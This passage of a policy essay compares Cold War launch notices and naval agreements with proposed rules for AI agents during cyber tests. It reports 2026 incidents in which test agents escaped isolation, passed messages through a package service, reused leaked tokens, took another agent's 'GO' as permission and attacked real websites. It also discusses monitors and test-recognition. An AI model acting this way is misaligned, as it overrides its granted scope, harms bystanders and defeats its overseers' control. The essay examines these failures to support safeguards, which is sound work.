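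With a notice like this, an officer who sees a launch can check whether it comes from the right place on the right day and is heading for the announced target area. Notice of the Soviet training launch in March 1980 would have given American officers a harmless explanation for the missiles, though not for the apparent path of one of them. For submarine launches, the negotiators let a notice give only the sea or the quarter of the ocean from which the missile will come, so that an enemy would learn almost nothing about where to find the submarine.

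A launch notice doesn't have to mean that the launch is a test. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before it fired its new Oreshnik missile in a real attack on the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Washington learned from the notice that the missile was not headed for the United States.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extends launch notices to about 150 states and covers space rockets as well as ballistic missiles. China, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined, and the code does not cover cruise missiles like the one India fired by accident. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, complaining that the United States was sending none. The United States began sending them in 2010. China has refused a launch notification agreement with the United States, but it notified Washington of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in 2024.

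The 1995 alarm over the Norwegian rocket, whose launch notice never reached the radar crews, helped lead to a June 2000 agreement between the American and Russian presidents to open a joint centre in Moscow. There, 16 Americans and 19 Russians would have worked together around the clock, sharing data from both countries' warning systems. If a Russian satellite mistook sunlight for missiles again, the Russian officers could have checked at once whether American sensors had detected anything. They could not have fully trusted American data about an American attack, but they could have learned a lot about other countries' launches. The governments quarrelled over money, taxes, liability and American missile defences, and eventually gave up without opening the centre.

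### What is left in 2026

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive schemes have failed. The status given for each agreement below comes mainly from their study. The latest confirmation of the 1971 agreement's status is in Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

| Agreement | Status |
|---|---|
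| Hotline (1963) | No known withdrawal |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | In force in January 2020, no known withdrawal since |
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | In force, though the navies have missed some yearly reviews |
| Launch notices (1988) | In force, and both sides appear to comply |
| Notice of strategic exercises (1989) | In force |
| Vienna Document (2011 version) | Still exists, but Russia stopped supplying its yearly military data in 2023 |
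| Hague Code (2002) | Active, with compliance hard to check |
| Joint warning centre (2000) | Abandoned before opening |

The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, but the launch agreement does not depend on it. Because the notices are confidential, the main evidence that both sides comply is that neither has accused the other of a breach. The Vienna Document's prospects are poorer. In December 2026 the head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks questioned whether the OSCE, the organisation behind the document, should have any role in future arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

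### What success depended on

The agreements worked best when each side knew whom it was dealing with. A Soviet destroyer flew a flag and belonged to a navy whose admirals came to the yearly review. Pedrozo, who opposes a similar agreement with China, points out that it would often be less clear there whom the other side was dealing with. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag a cable towed by the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and then stopped in its path. An agreement between navies would not bind cargo ships, and a government can deny responsibility for their actions.

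Repeated contact gave both sides something to lose. A member of the American delegation thought the Soviet navy valued the reviews because they gave it a relationship with the Americans that the other Soviet services lacked. This may explain why the navy stopped the harassment so quickly in 1983. In February 2022, Russia was about to wreck its relations with the other states at the Vienna meetings anyway, so a bad reputation there did it little further harm.

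The forces also had to be observable. Satellites can photograph tanks and radar can track a missile, so a state that gives false notice risks being caught. The superpowers made no rules for encounters between submarines, which depend on staying hidden.

The Vienna procedure for requesting an explanation and holding a meeting can take four days, which is fast enough for an army that needs weeks to assemble. Officers facing a missile warning have only minutes. For missiles, negotiators therefore arranged for the information to be exchanged the day before a launch, so that the officer on duty would already have it when the alarm came.

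## What rules could keep tests from being mistaken for attacks among AI agents?

The agreements on ships and missiles worked because each side could see what the other was doing and knew whom to complain to. An AI agent that logs in as an accounts clerk doesn't show whose it is, and even the company that started it may not know what it is doing, as happened with OpenAI in July 2026. Four questions help to judge a proposed rule for such agents: whether an attacker can fake it, whether it spoils the test, whether the agent will act on it, and who pays for it.

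### Rules between governments

In 2021 the military technology specialists Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", a version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement for machines, in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. States would agree in advance on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet, so there would be less doubt about whether a person had intended what a machine did. The report also discusses marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of some areas.

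The proposal suits drones at sea much better than agents that break into computers. A drone can show good conduct by keeping its distance, which is hard to fake, but a marking on a computer network is a line of text that any attacker can copy.

Sarah Shoker and colleagues reported a broader list of measures from a 2023 workshop that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley. The list includes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published safety reports on models, watermarks for AI-made content, joint red-team exercises and shared evaluations. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, published a study the same year that sorts the risks such measures should address, including miscalculation and escalation. Most of the workshop's measures would help governments understand one another's AI systems when there is no crisis. A hotline could help during a false alarm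 if the people at the other end know what their agents are doing.

Incident sharing has the best evidence behind it, from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and found three incidents within a day. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular, the company that had built Anthropic's exercises, told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from its test environment. OpenAI's disclosure had led other companies to look, and they found incidents that neither they nor the victims they reached had noticed.

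The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and let outside researchers investigate the worst, with access to the models, the full records and the staff. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A company that reports an incident risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, while its competitors can learn from the report without taking those risks, so voluntary reporting is likely to be patchy.

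Governments have mostly agreed on principles. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. Britain now wants a wider agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the core principle that humans must always keep control over AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

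Britain hopes to reach agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says Britain will seek one before introducing its own dedicated AI law. Of the compact's three parts, incident reporting would do most to keep tests from being mistaken for attacks. Independent checks depend on methods that are still weak. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. None of the three parts would tell a defender during an incident whose agent is in the network.

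### Identity papers for agents

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, along with information about what it is and who is responsible for it. ChatGPT's browsing agent has done part of this since 2025 by signing its requests to websites, which lets a website check that a request comes from OpenAI's service. The signature does not show what the user asked the agent to do.

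In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a scheme for *authenticated delegation*. It extends the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the person, a second identifies the agent, and a third, which the person issues, specifies what the agent may do for them and until when. A service that receives all three can refuse any request that goes beyond what the person permitted.

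The Hugging Face incident shows what agents do without such a scheme. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system, recognised that it had no authority to do so, and paused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that another agent then wrote "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. No person had given permission, so under South's scheme the message would have carried no valid token. But the agent would still have had to check for one, and an agent looking for a reason to continue might not. It is safer to have ordinary software check for a valid token and block the action if there isn't one, because the outcome then doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

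Delegation also has a problem that better cryptography cannot fix. A token can prove that somebody authorised the agent without proving that this person had the right to authorise an attack on the target. The Michigan Democrats could have issued a valid token for their phishing test without the national committee knowing about the test.

### A signed notice arrives during an intrusion

Suppose a bank files a notice with an outside registry before each test. The notice lists the targets, the hours, the actions the red team may take, and the accounts and addresses it will use. The bank's control team signs the notice with a private key, a secret number that only the team should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing a single word in the notice makes the check fail.

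At 2:40 a.m. the defender agent finds such a notice in the clerk's session, with a valid signature. The agent can conclude that somebody with the control team's key once signed this text. A thief could have copied the notice from last year's test, so the agent also checks its date and target, and checks the registry to see whether it is still in force. If it is, the agent knows that a test is under way tonight, but not whether this session is part of it.

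A list of the accounts and addresses the red team will use can help agents tell a test from an attack. Suppose that on nights with a test, the red team produces 1,000 suspicious sessions for every one from a real intruder. Suppose also that the red team uses the listed accounts and addresses in 999 of every 1,000 sessions, and that an intruder who hasn't seen the list matches it by luck one time in 100.

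| What the agent knows | Chance of a real intruder |
|---|---|
| A test is under way | 0.1% |
| The session matches the listed account and address | 0.001% |
| The session does not match | 50% |

A mismatch raises the probability of an intruder well above the 9% at which the agent should isolate a machine, but leaves it far below the 98% needed to strike back. This works only if the red team keeps to its list. If it strayed in one session out of 20, a mismatch would mean only a 2% chance of an intruder, too low to justify isolating the machine.

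A thief who has stolen the key can write a notice that matches the thief's own session in every detail, so even a perfect match can't rule out an attack. If thieves wrote one in 200 matching notices, the chance of an attack behind a matching notice is at least 0.5%, however many details match. On an ordinary server, the agent can accept that risk and keep watching. On a payment system, where a missed attack might do 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the agent should isolate the machine when the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1%, so it should isolate the machine despite the notice.

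A second signature, from a key that the testing firm keeps elsewhere, would make forgery harder. The registry can also cancel a stolen key once somebody notices the theft. Until then, the best protection is to call a named contact on a number the bank stored beforehand, because a number printed in the notice may be the thief's.

A real attacker might also strike during the announced window without using the key. The agent can catch most such attackers by checking the list of accounts and addresses, but one who has broken into the red team's computers will match the list, so the agent should also watch what the session does. If the session starts copying customer records that the notice puts off limits, the agent should isolate it, whether an attacker or a careless tester is running it. A safe notice lets the agent postpone only its response to the listed actions, and never grants anyone access.

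A secret test would be ruined if the agent could read the notice beforehand. The registry could keep the notice sealed and reveal whether the event is a test only after the agent has recorded what it intends to do. The testers would then learn how the agent responds to an apparent attack, and the bank would avoid the damage a drastic response could cause. The bank would have to pay for the registry and for somebody to answer the phone at night. A large bank already has a control team that could take those calls, but a small firm may not.

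### What an agent may do without asking

The simplest rule against escalation is to give defender agents no means of acting outside their own network, and no other proposal does as well on all four questions. The rule doesn't rely on a signal that an attacker could fake, and tests can go on as before. It also doesn't depend on the agent's obedience, because the agent lacks the tools to break it. The agent's owner gives up the ability to disable an attacker's computer, but that ability is worth little once the agent has isolated its own machines. In the Hugging Face case, using it would have meant disabling a bystander's computer.

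Requiring human approval for irreversible steps works less well, because it depends on how carefully people look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. Those reviewers had time to think. A security officer who has approved 50 harmless requests in one night may well approve a harmful 51st. The rule works best if the agent rarely has to ask, so it should cover deleting data and shutting down payment servers, but not isolating a laptop.

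Rules could also cover what to do when nobody can explain an alarm. For the most severe alerts about its own agents, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This suits a developer running tests, who loses only some computing time by stopping, but a hospital could not sensibly apply the same rule to its patient records.

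The rule might still have failed in June, when on-call staff traced an alert to a known test and let the test continue, because they could have called the alert a false positive. The rule should also require evidence that the activity is within scope.

### Rules for the people who run tests

Since the summer of 2026, testers have changed their practices more than anyone else. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says it follows them too. AISI and OpenAI have announced similar changes.

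Every prompt now has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Testers should also repeat these limits during the run, because reminders of scope soon became less effective in Anthropic's replays. Stating only some of the limits can fail. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside providers. A list of forbidden systems can't cover everything, so it is better to forbid everything the prompt doesn't explicitly allow.

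Testers also need targets whose names belong to nobody else. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's account of its investigation, says the company normally checks whether an invented name matches a real business, but in this case it missed a little-known website. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before every run, because people keep registering new names. Internet standards reserve some endings, such as ".test", that nobody can register, but these immediately reveal to a model that it is in a test. Buying the invented company's web address costs a few dollars and keeps the test realistic. Neither method stops a model from going to a site with a similar name, as one did in Irregular's tests.

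Isolating a test is harder than it sounds. Anthropic wants cyber tests to run without internet access by default, and wants testers to confirm before every evaluation that access is blocked. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. AISI used to grant internet access routinely in its cyber tests and now requires staff to justify it. Irregular objects that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can miss part of the threat.

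A compromise is to let agents download tools through an intermediary. OpenAI's agents could reach only an internal service that fetched software packages for them, and they used it both to leave each other messages and to get out of their isolated environment. OpenAI had tested the set-up, but the agents found unknown flaws. Isolation therefore needs a second safeguard in case it fails.

Tasks that nobody could solve were one cause of the trouble. OpenAI reports that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Hard tasks also keep agents busy for longer, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic and AISI now want testers to confirm that every task has a solution. But a test of whether a model can find an unknown weakness would lose its hardest tasks if testers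 had to solve them all first. For such tests, letting agents give up without penalty is the better remedy. In Anthropic's replays, the internal research model always took this option soon after losing its target. Once it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

Live monitoring is the second safeguard. Anthropic's new monitor looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all tests where its stronger models use tools, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic built its monitor after the incidents, and OpenAI improved its existing monitors using lessons from its own, so good results on the same incidents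 were to be expected. The monitor in Anthropic's coding product, which was built for other purposes, did worse. Anthropic found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, probably because that attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

Irregular explains that monitoring is hard because nearly everything an agent does in a hacking test looks malicious, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 100, it would raise at least 100 false alarms for every real incident. Stopping flagged runs could still be worthwhile. If an attack on a stranger is 1,000 times as bad as losing a run, a tester should stop any run with more than a 0.1% chance of being a real attack, and for a flagged run that chance would be close to 1%. The monitor should therefore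 stop the run at once, and people can sort out the false alarms later.

When a test reaches a stranger's systems, the tester should notify the stranger promptly. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and wrote to the affected organisations on 27 July. AISI told GitHub, helped to remove what the agents had left behind and contacted others affected. Victims would find out sooner if they could identify the tester themselves. Researchers who scan the whole internet often put a web page on the scanning computer that explains the project and says how to complain. An attacker could put up the same page, but a call to the university named on it would expose the lie. If OpenAI's server had carried such a page, Hugging Face might have learned in less than a week whose agents had broken in.

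These changes have caused large delays. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. Companies of that size can handle such delays more easily than an outside tester like Irregular, which usually has two or three days to run thousands of simulations.

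### Rules for the model

Claude's constitution tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary does not apply. It also tells Claude to think about what would be at stake if the situation were real, and to accept that it may have to report a task as impossible. Anthropic published these instructions in January 2026, before it released Mythos 5, but the model still made just the kind of errors they are meant to prevent, so having the rule was clearly not enough.

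OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for models, focuses on keeping agents within an agreed scope and limiting side effects. OpenAI says it is now training models to keep to their original permissions even when they find exposed passwords or other agents try to persuade them otherwise. An agent can follow such a rule without deciding whether its situation is real or a test. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognized as real because it believed it had permission. A rule about scope might have stopped that attack, whereas a rule that depended on whether the target was real would not have.

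Developers can teach a model a rule in a way that doesn't carry over to new situations. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. This is worse than not training the model at all, because the higher score hides the remaining problem. Training on documents about its constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably did improve behaviour in situations quite different from those in the training material.

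Bad training has a clearer effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that past models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while Anthropic's eight ordinary models never did. When the company froze its training tasks for a month in spring 2026, it found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. Fixing such tasks may help as much as any new rule.

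The newest models follow the rules better in simulation. Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning in 12 scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both averaged less than 2. On coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing the limits of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that cleaner training tasks are the main reason for the improvement, but these experiments don't rule out that the newer models are better at recognising tests.

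Instructions and surrounding software can also greatly change how a model behaves. OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Testers leave these out to see what the model can do without them, so strangers might meet the least restrained version of the model during a test.

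Caution can also make agents less usable, as Anthropic's staff found with the version of Mythos 5 that had practised accepting failure. A rule about what a defender agent must treat as real should cover only the people its response would affect.

### Should testers tell models the truth?

Nobody at Anthropic meant to deceive the models that were wrongly told they were offline, but developers do deceive models on purpose in other tests, using invented companies, executives and emergencies. A model that learns this has less reason to believe the next briefing. If a developer says "this is real" in 999 tests for every real case, the model learns nothing from the statement, much as the officer in Hawaii learned nothing from "this is not a drill" once it was part of the drill.

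Those who favour honesty argue that if a developer discovers that an exercise is connected to the internet, the model needs to believe the developer's warning immediately. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when a message stated plainly that the machine was on the public internet, but a model with more experience of false messages might have taken this one for part of the exercise.

Developers have an equally practical reason to conceal tests. A developer cannot find out whether a model would blackmail an executive by telling it that the executive is fictional, because the model would then be responding to a different situation. Fable 5.2's drop in cheating after one line about a benchmark shows how much such information can change a model's behavior. The developer cannot run the test with a real executive either. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that it cares about being honest with Claude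 but has to weigh this against the need to test it in artificial scenarios, and that it hopes to find ways for Claude to trust it when it counts.

A developer could reserve a channel for certain real messages, using a signature that the model's software can verify and that never appears in a fictional test. If the channel worked too well, though, a missing signature would help the model identify tests. Suppose one apparent emergency in 100 is real. If every real one came with a signed message, a model could safely treat all the others as tests. If half of them did, the chance that an unsigned emergency is real would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. In practice, most real emergencies would reach the model through customers who cannot sign anything, so the model would have to understand that a missing signature should mean very little.

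Anthropic now avoids much of the conflict by asking testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a setup error leaves the model online, which would make the claim false. It also doesn't reveal whether the environment is real. The change does little harm to a hacking test, because a model can show what it can do without believing it is offline.

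AI developers could reasonably test their models the way banks test their staff. Bank staff know that their employer will test them but not when, and nobody lies to them about what they may lawfully do. A developer could truthfully tell its models the same thing and still use invented executives in its tests. It would have to stop making false statements about networks and permissions, because those are the ones that can lead an agent to enter a stranger's computer. This would settle only the most dangerous part of the dispute, since a model may still doubt everything else it reads in a test.

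### What exists so far

| Rule | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope, checked isolation and live monitoring in tests | In use or being introduced at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI | Replays and records of past incidents |
| Training models to stop when a task is impossible | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI | Less biased reasoning in Anthropic's simulations |
| Care before treating a situation as unreal | In use, in Claude's constitution | Mythos 5 failed, newer models do better in simulation |
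| Boundaries phrased as instructions | In use at Anthropic and its partners | No published comparison with the old wording |
| Pausing unexplained activity after 30 minutes | In use at OpenAI | No published results |
| Signed requests from agents | In use for some web agents | Proves which service sent a request, not its purpose |
| Delegation tokens for agents | Proposed, using established login protocols | Not tested against the mistakes described here |
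| Sealed test notices for defender agents | On paper | Calculations only |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | On paper | Analogy with the 1972 naval agreement |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | None yet |

The rules in use mostly bind the companies that wrote them. Most of the rules that would help another organization's defender agent during an intrusion have not yet been put into practice. The exception is a ban on counterattacks, which any company can adopt now by not giving its agent the tools to carry them out.
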